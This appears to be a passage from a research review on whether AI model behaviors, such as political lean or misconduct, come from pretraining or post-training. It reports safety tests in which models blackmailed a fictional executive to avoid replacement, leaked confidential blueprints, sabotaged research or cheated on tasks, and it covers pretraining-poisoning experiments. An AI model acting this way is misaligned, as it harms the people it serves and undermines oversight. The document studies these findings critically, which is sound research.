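Removing examples may also be the wrong test when many similar examples teach the same behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to choose 2.5% of a fine-tuning set and either deleted those examples or rewrote their answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the examples thought to help most with refusal lowered it to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the chosen examples so that the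 assistant complied lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random ones.

The influence scores had found examples with unusual power to change the model, even though those examples weren't necessary for it to refuse. An example can therefore matter for controlling a behavior without being necessary for it. This doesn't show that the original examples caused the behavior, because the rewritten answers added something new.

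For the liberal lean that Rosser and Lee couldn't filter out, the obvious category to test is all the assistant-style text in midtraining and fine-tuning together. Removing it would make the lean impossible to measure, because the model couldn't hold a conversation. The model they tested from before midtraining gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time. A better test would keep the text but rewrite its political answers to be neutral. If the finished assistant still leaned liberal, the lean would have to come from pretraining or from something less visible in the rewritten data.

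## Whether political opinions are present before post-training

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether a model already has political opinions when pretraining ends, but they asked about different opinions, and their measures can give different results for the same model. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances on policy closely follow the slant of their training data, even in most base models, which supports people who blame the web for models' political opinions. Bladon and Bent found that base models are close to neutral on conflicts between two countries, while chat models take sides. Their result supports people who blame the companies.

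### Early comparisons of base and chat models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, most resembled political moderates and people with low incomes. Two of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, most resembled liberals and people earning over $100,000. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

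The scores also show that "resembled liberals" can mislead. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721. The tuned model scored lower with every political group, but the drop was smallest for liberals. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

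Santurkar and colleagues warn against attributing the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models to annotators, because OpenAI hasn't published the data behind its commercial models or details of the workforce. The groups that the tuned models resembled do match the workers OpenAI had described for an earlier model, many of whom were young and had degrees.

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models leaned left. The base models scored near the center, about where random answers would have put them, possibly because many of their answers were close to random. About 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for chat models, and the automatic grader agreed with a human reader on only 56% of a sample of base-model answers.

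Rozado therefore called the base-model results inconclusive. A model might learn a left-wing lean from the web but show it only after fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. This possibility complicates every later comparison of base and chat models.

### The political slant of training data

Ceron and colleagues avoided part of the problem by examining the training data first. They sampled documents from the training datasets of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, chosen because the datasets don't overlap. They then used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

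| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

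The real imbalance may be larger, because on news articles that people had already rated, the labeling method found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The fine-tuning and preference data have the smallest shares of political documents, but the political documents in the fine-tuning data are the most one-sided.

The researchers next measured stances on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration, and law and order. They asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions and sampling each one 30 times. A model that always supports a policy scores 1 on that issue, and one that always opposes it scores −1. For the documents, they calculated

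stance of the data = (supporting − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. For the OLMo 3 base model, the correlation with its pretraining data was already 0.92. After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that wasn't statistically significant because many of its answers were invalid.

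Ceron and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish cause. Each is based on only eight points. The pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's stances would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong opinions are. Suppose the documents score +0.8, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.6 on four issues. A base model that scores +0.08, +0.04, −0.02 and −0.06 has a correlation of 1 with them, and so does a chat model that scores exactly the same as the documents, even though the chat model's opinions are ten times as strong. A high correlation in a base model therefore means that its preferences point the same way as the data, but they may be so faint that post-training could still account for nearly everything a user would notice.

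Something like this seems to happen in OLMo 3, though to a lesser degree. Its versions from different training stages leaned the same way on all eight issues and differed only in how strongly. On two of the issues, the base model's stance was too weak to be statistically significant. Even where the base model had a clear stance, it may not have come from the web, because midtraining had already included assistant-style text.

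### Which country models side with

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short scenarios about a clash between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to answers A and B. They swapped the countries and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first answer.

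The researchers then asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favors China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to something other than the conflict. As a coherence filter, the researchers kept a scenario only if the preference flipped between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. That left 31 scenarios. A looser threshold of 50% left 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the effects.

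The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model picks China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor.

| Model | Maker | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

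Qwen's base model showed no preference for China, with nearly even odds, but after post-training the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The simplest version of the web explanation does not easily account for the base model's result, because Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's pretraining data as mainly Chinese.

The evidence for the general pattern is much weaker. All three Western models moved against China, so six of the seven models moved toward what the paper counts as their maker's side. Seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's shift is by far the largest. "The maker's side" is also a loose description of the Western results. Mistral is a French company, but its chat model was biased against France in English (−1.46) and favored it only when the researchers asked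 in French (+0.45).

GLM's base model had strong preferences among countries, and they shrank after post-training. Every other model showed the opposite pattern. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released "base" version had already been trained on instruction data. They leave GLM out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still count it among the six models that moved toward their maker's side. Without GLM, five of six models did so, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

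Qwen's preference held up when the researchers reworded the question or used invented countries, where it favored "Zhaodong" and disfavored "Bretherland". But even in Qwen, the clearest case, the preference fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when they asked it to explain its reasoning before answering, and its actual choices split almost evenly.

A base model with a neutral score may also have a preference that this kind of question doesn't bring out. Mistral's base model gave answers A and B a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score means very little. The other base models nearly always chose A or B, but their choices may not match what they would write in an essay about the same conflict. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training installed the bias or only made an existing one measurable. They think Qwen's case suggests that post-training installed it.

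### Before-and-after comparisons on left-right issues

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, on issues closer to those Ceron and colleagues studied. They asked the base and chat versions of three models policy questions from a large US election survey and placed the answers on the same scale as real voters' answers. On the 2022 questions, Strong Democrats averaged −3.06, and all three chat models scored around −2.75. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.4 points to the left of its base version, compared with 2.9 points for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. All three chat models also scored to the left of their base versions on the 2024 questions.

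Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced or greatly amplified the lean. "Amplified" fits Llama better, because its base model already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats, though it scored closer to the center on the 2024 questions. Llama was by far the largest of the three models. Political opinions may show more clearly in the output of larger base models, but one model isn't enough to tell.

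Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found the same general pattern in the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with base models scoring near zero and chat models further left. But a score near zero may not mean that a model's answers are moderate, because left-wing and right-wing answers can average out. In the 88,110 responses they collected, the smaller Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond" to the statement.

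Part of the gap in the other studies probably comes from asking base models questions in a form they can't handle. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that "yes" and "no" are usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens after a political question. The researchers therefore put examples of answered questions in the prompt to give the base model a pattern to continue. Measured this way, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, though it reversed the model's lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

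### How both findings can be right

A base model imitates many writers, so its average opinion can be neutral even if it has learned strong views on both sides. Suppose half of its training texts about immigration argue for more of it and half for less. If post-training makes the model write only like the first half, it will consistently express a strong opinion in favor of immigration without having learned any new arguments. In the terms used earlier, post-training has elicited the opinion rather than taught it, since the model could already argue for immigration after pretraining.

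Aldahoul and colleagues found some evidence that language models acquire consistent political opinions during post-training. The base models they tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

The subject of the opinion probably matters too. People who write about environmental protection mostly favor it, so a base model would lean the same way. The web has plenty of text blaming either side in a clash between two countries, and the two views may roughly cancel out. That would explain why Ceron and colleagues found stances in base models while Bladon and Bent found almost none. This is only a guess, because the two studies had no models in common. OLMo 3 would be a good model to test it on, since its training data is public for every stage. Bladon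 and Bent propose using OLMo's intermediate versions to find which part of post-training matters.

### Which part of post-training changes opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout post-training. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular datasets, with a separate copy of each model for each dataset. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer's stance on the subject as supportive, opposed or neutral.

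The same base model acquired different opinions from different datasets. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, and the change was essentially complete after a tenth of the training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly affected neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. These changes match the datasets. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

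Each pair of copies started from the same base model, so this is good causal evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data shapes a chatbot's opinions, even when nobody chose the data for its politics. The models changed quickly, which suggests that they were switching between answers they could already give. Alpaca's effect may also reflect agreeableness more than politics, since Bhatia and colleagues note that machine-written training sets tend to be overly supportive.

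Post-training can also make models express opinions less often. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in Gemma's base model to 22.1% in its chat version. Llama went from 0% to 11.4%, and Qwen from 5.1% to 16.2%.

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, preference training on two standard datasets changed models' opinions less than fine-tuning did. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, because support on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods.

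To test a clearer signal, the team had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for it by 53 points. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, barely changed the model's support, probably because PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Raters' politics can therefore affect a model, but only if the answers they compare differ politically and the training method lets the model change enough. This makes liberal annotators a less likely explanation for the political lean of models trained on ordinary preference data.

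Supervised fine-tuning is a more likely source, and Ceron and colleagues found the most lopsided political content there. But the title of Bladon and Bent's paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, makes the wrong distinction, because fine-tuning examples are data too, and other models wrote many of the ones used for OLMo 3. Rozado suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's left-wing lean might have spread to other companies' models through text that ChatGPT had written, though he doubted that this could explain the lean in all 24 chat models. If it explains some of them, those models picked up the lean in post-training, but that leaves open whether ChatGPT had it before its own post-training.

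### The experiment that would decide

Comparing a base model with its chat version can't settle the dispute, because only the chat version answers questions reliably. A developer could make a fairer comparison by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one on the usual corpus and one on a politically balanced corpus, and then giving both the same chat post-training. Adding a third model with the usual pretraining and politically neutral post-training would test Rozado's suggestion that neutral fine-tuning can reveal a political lean learned from the web.

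| Pretraining | Post-training | If pretraining is enough | If post-training is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | Leans left | Leans left | Leans left |
| Balanced | Usual | Neutral | Leans left | Neutral |
| Usual | Neutral | Leans left | Neutral | Neutral |

Real results would be less tidy, and each version would need several runs. But the change to the corpus could be small. In Dolma 3, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.67% of all documents, so the developer could replace that surplus with neutral pages on the same subjects. Finding the documents to replace would be harder, since Ceron and colleagues' classifier missed many left-leaning articles. The developer would also have to make the same change to the midtraining data.

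The closest existing experiment is about brands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which contained none of the planted text. The researchers tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favored the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

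When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the largest base model preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap shrank less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

These base models had a clear preference that fine-tuning mostly removed, the reverse of Rozado's hidden lean. If political slant behaved the same way, little of the slant a model absorbed from the web would reach its users, and the lean they see would come mainly from post-training. But Graf and colleagues planted a few dozen short texts about each pair of brands, while political slant appears in a huge number of documents and arguments. Their fine-tuning data, chosen for chat and safety, may also have taught the models to compare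 brands evenhandedly.

Other pretraining effects have lasted longer. The effects of text about AI weakened but survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' models, which were about five times as large. A political version of the experiment would therefore need models at least that large and would have to vary the slant of the whole corpus instead of planting a few claims.

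## Whether stories about evil AI caused models to blackmail

Tice and colleagues added text about AI behaving badly to their small models' training data. Such text is also a widely reported explanation for a failure in much larger models. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail in a 2025 safety test was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic knows more than anyone else about how it trained Claude, but it published much less evidence about where the behavior came from than about how to stop it.

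### The 2025 blackmail test

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays Alex, an AI that manages email for a fictional company. The system prompt usually gives it a goal, such as serving American interests. Alex learns from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon with a model that has different goals, and that Johnson is having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%, although nothing in their instructions told them to.

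The researchers built the scenario to produce bad behavior. They kept revising the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often, and they planted emails implying that honest alternatives would fail. Anthropic also warns that a model might have used the affair simply because it was so prominent, a "Chekhov's gun" effect named after the rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later.

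When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the scenario was a cause of the blackmail in the counterfactual sense. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a different change, adding an outside channel for escalating problems, cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models.

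The scenario can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models rarely or never blackmailed anyone in it. GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs, Qwen3-235B in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Some difference in how developers built or trained the models must account for the gap. That difference probably isn't exposure to stories about evil AI, since all the models were presumably trained on web text full of them.

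### From a hypothesis to a headline

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post behind Anthropic's statement, considered three hypotheses about the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
2. It had spread from other parts of post-training, such as the training that builds skills.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

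They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They suggest that in this unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character would. The idea draws on the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah had set out three months earlier in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). On that view, a model can still take on characters that post-training doesn't select. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as part of the "concerning baggage" that comes with being an AI.

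According to the third hypothesis, the behavior came from pretraining, and Anthropic failed to remove it because of a gap in safety training. But pretraining covers trillions of words, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which of them mattered. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, attributes the behavior to the pretrained model and insufficient post-training without naming stories about evil AI as the source.

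News reports made the claim narrower and more certain. Euronews (2026) quoted the statement about "internet text" but described the cause as fictional stories. A TechCrunch report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, took the statement as a sign that fiction can have "a real effect" on AI models. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Its version of the quotation also left out the word "original", which had hinted that a behavior's source might differ from the reason it persists.

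The press's emphasis on fiction had a basis in the technical post. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the post's sentence about science fiction, including the qualifier "most likely", but omitted the qualifier from its headline.

### What Anthropic's experiments tested

Kutasov and colleagues first changed the AI's name in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. If so, calling the AI Alex may have made blackmail more likely in the 2025 test. But in the sabotage test, the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

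The team then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of machine-written fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. After some ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

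This is good causal evidence that the added text helped, but the comparison model received no extra documents, so the experiment doesn't show that the stories had to be about AI. Stories about people who lose their jobs and behave decently might have helped too. Kutasov and colleagues are uncertain what such stories need to contain, though they suspect that portraying good mental health is important.

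Supervised fine-tuning had an even larger effect on a related measure, the average rate of misbehavior in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that included more reasoning about ethics and values lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same result. The success of this training does not show that Claude blackmailed people because the web contains too little ethical advice.

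In the experiment most relevant to the first two hypotheses, Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Misbehavior fell, when it should have risen if post-training were encouraging it. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is reasonable evidence against the first hypothesis and weak evidence against the second, which is about the rest of post-training. Those other parts of post-training can cause misbehavior. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarizes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research.

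None of these experiments removed the suspected text from the pretraining data. To test the statement on X directly, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a model without stories about evil AI, give it Claude 4's post-training, and run the blackmail test on it.

### Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus

The more general hypothesis is older than Anthropic's statement. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed that descriptions of misaligned AI in training data could make models misaligned, an effect he called self-fulfilling misalignment. Some suggestive evidence already existed, including influence scores that linked a model's stated wish to keep running to a passage about HAL 9000. But Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

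Tice and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the text about AI in the training data of base models. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. For one model, they replaced most documents about AI with other text from the same corpus. For others, they added machine-written documents about AI behaving badly or well to the full corpus, and these made up about 1% of the data.

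The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a high-stakes situation and offering the AI an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, so those questions test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

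| AI text in the training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, new questions | Chat model, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad-AI documents added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
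| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The figures are the percentage of misaligned choices, and those for chat models are from tests without a system prompt.

Removing text about AI from the pretraining data is the closest anyone has come to testing whether stories about evil AI caused models to blackmail. It lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the new ones. After models trained with and without that text received the same post-training, the gap between them on the matched questions shrank to 4 points, or to about 10 when the system prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant.

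The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret, however, because guessing would score 50%. Always picking the first option would also score 50%, since the researchers presented the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so that tendency, rather than expectations about AI, may explain part of its gap with the filtered model.

Adding documents about bad AI throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the matched questions and didn't change it on the new ones. After post-training, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that exposure to a lot of bad behavior early in training may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. The result counts against the view that more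 stories about evil AI must produce a worse assistant.

Timing mattered a lot. When the team added the bad-AI documents only in midtraining or at the end, the misalignment rate rose to between 60% and 74%, even on new questions, although they used less than a tenth as many documents. Post-training reduced the effect but left these models about 10 points worse than the unfiltered one. Novels and film summaries in a web corpus are normally spread throughout pretraining, so the condition in which the harm disappeared is probably more realistic. A developer that repeats such text in midtraining might get a worse result.

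Each model in the table comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The largest effects are too big to be due to chance, and the scores are too far from 50% to come from guessing. They are good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about what an AI should do. The first part of Anthropic's claim, that such text has some effect, is therefore well supported. But these models were too weak to manage a company's email, so Tice and colleagues couldn't run anything like the blackmail test. They instead measured which action a model would choose in a short scenario.

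### Whether such text was the main cause

Some people worried that scenarios about dangerous AI, such as "AI 2027", might make AI misbehave. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", replied in 2025 that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does. It pointed out that Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write online care less about.

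This argument is good for Claude's everyday behavior but weaker for the blackmail test. A reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation differs enough from its post-training. Anthropic later gave essentially the same explanation. If that explanation is right, Claude should behave well in ordinary chats, because the safety training covered them.

The AI Futures Project also discussed a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic, in which Claude models became more likely to cheat after training on fake documents describing Claude as often cheating on tasks. The group objected that fine-tuning gave the documents far more weight than they would have in a pretraining corpus, and that even simple post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' results partly support both objections. Bad-AI documents had a much smaller effect when they were spread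 through pretraining, and they did no lasting harm. But the effect of documents added late in training survived post-training.

Documents can also change what a model believes about AI without protecting it from later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that cheating on tasks is compatible with being well aligned. The model defended this belief even in debates and under adversarial questioning. The belief was meant to keep the model from misbehaving in other ways after it learned to cheat, but it still misbehaved. Prompts that presented cheating as acceptable during training prevented this much better. Tice and colleagues likewise found that pretraining on documents about good AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the models on bad advice.

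#### Rival explanations

The most direct criticism of Anthropic's statement came from a 2026 LessWrong essay, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*. The essay uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps create it. It accepts that models learn to imitate characters in pretraining and that this may cause some misbehavior, but it objects to the inference that text about evil AI in particular is responsible.

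In the discussion below the essay, the author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have drawn on stories about people who blackmail each other and acted like an angry employee about to lose a job. The planted emails would then have suggested the method. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak drive to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about well-behaved AI could have overwhelmed the tendency.

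| Explanation | Does the AI misbehave more under another name? | Do good-AI stories help? | Does removing evil-AI text help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about evil AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, a lot |
| Stories about human blackmail, plus planted clues | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| A drive to seek power from reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Anthropic's experiments answered the first two questions, but those answers are consistent with all three explanations. Only an answer to the third question would distinguish between them. The result about the model's name also fits the rival explanations, because safety training tied to the name Claude would restrain any bad tendency less under a different name.

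A critic of Anthropic pointed out that conversations about ethical dilemmas worked better than stories about good AI at stopping Claude from blackmailing. A commenter defending Anthropic replied that this doesn't count against stories about evil AI as a cause, since the best way to stop a behavior doesn't have to reveal what caused it. The commenter added that the success of the good-AI stories shows that expectations from pretraining still matter after standard post-training.

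Both points are right, but the first also weakens Anthropic's case. If fixing a problem doesn't necessarily reveal its cause, the good-AI stories can't show that bad-AI stories caused the blackmail. The commenter agrees that the evidence isn't conclusive, and suspects that role-playing and the contrived scenario were also large influences.

#### Signs in the 2025 results

Anthropic's statement describes text about AI that is "interested in self-preservation", and the 2025 tests offer some evidence on whether self-preservation was the motive. Anthropic ran a version of the blackmail test in which the AI faced replacement by a better model with the same goals. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs, which fits the explanation well, but GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 80% to about zero.

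A separate scenario kept the conflict over goals but guaranteed the AI that nobody would replace it. The AI could leak confidential blueprints to a company that shared its goal. GPT-4.1 leaked them in 99% of runs, and every model did so in at least some runs. These results suggest that fear of shutdown explains much less of the behavior in some models than in others. They don't rule out stories as a cause, because AIs that pursue their mission at any cost are also common in fiction.

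Another result is weak evidence against the idea that Claude thought it was in a dramatic story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If Claude misbehaved because it was continuing a story, one might expect at least as much blackmail when it thought the events were made up. The evidence is weak because an evaluation is not quite the same as a story, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

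#### How much removing the text might change

The filtered corpus gives the best available hint about the size of the effect. Removing most AI text eliminated 31% of the base model's misaligned choices on the matched questions and 45% on the new ones. After post-training, the reduction was between 12% and 34%, depending on the questions and the system prompt.

If the blackmail test worked the same way, text about AI would be a contributing cause but not the main one. The comparison is rough, since some of the remaining choices may have been guesses and Claude is a far more capable model. Still, it is the only evidence from removing such text, and it does not support the idea that Claude would have behaved well without that text.

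Claude must have learned in pretraining what blackmail is and how people use it. There is also good evidence that Anthropic's safety training left a gap. For example, in another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises, and the model improved faster on the misbehavior tests even though the tools were useless for the tasks. It is plausible that text about evil AI was the main reason for the blackmail, but Anthropic stated this guess with more confidence than its experiments justify.

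### Whether fiction was to blame

The claim about fiction has the least support, because no experiment has removed fiction alone. Tice and colleagues' filter, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, searched for 32 names of fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also for 151 general terms such as "LLM" and the names of AI companies. It also removed any document that mentioned something like a robot together with a negative word such as "dangerous". One discarded document was a news article about a public discussion of military ethics. The improvement from filtering could have come from removing news, technical papers or essays as easily as from removing novels.

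The bad-AI documents can't settle whether stories caused the blackmail either, because the researchers did not test the different types of document separately. The documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters.

Tice and colleagues tested fiction about *good* AI. For one set of stories, they rewrote classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another set featured a virtuous character represented by a special symbol. Adding either set in midtraining reduced misaligned choices far less than adding documents about an AI facing the kinds of decisions in the test. The researchers suggest this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, and because their small models may not have been able to apply lessons from everyday adventures to high-stakes decisions.

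That contrasts with Anthropic's success with fiction, but the two experiments used very different models and stories. Kutasov and colleagues wrote stories that explain an AI character's reasons and inner state, which are probably more instructive than a story about a loyal companion on a raft. Their experiment that cut blackmail to 19% also relied heavily on nonfiction about Claude's constitution. In both studies, a clear account of how an AI ought to behave seems to help, and it may matter less whether that account comes in a story.

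Articles about AI risk often explain, step by step, why an AI with almost any goal might resist shutdown, and models gave similar reasoning in the blackmail test. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that real examples of chatbots in pretraining data overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while discussions of future superintelligence focus on the risk of misalignment. An AI agent that controls a company's email may resemble the superintelligence in those discussions more than it resembles a chatbot. If so, research papers and blog posts, including those written by people trying to prevent such behavior, could have contributed to the blackmail as much as films.

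More recent failures also look less like science fiction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Some of that improvement may be specific to the test, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like it. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations less like the test.

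*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues for leaving stories about psychotic AI out of pretraining but keeping essays that explain why an AI might seek power. It argues that a highly capable model could work out those reasons for itself, for instance from human history. Developers may not need to filter at all. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding documents about good AI worked much better than removing text, and doing both brought little further benefit after post-training.

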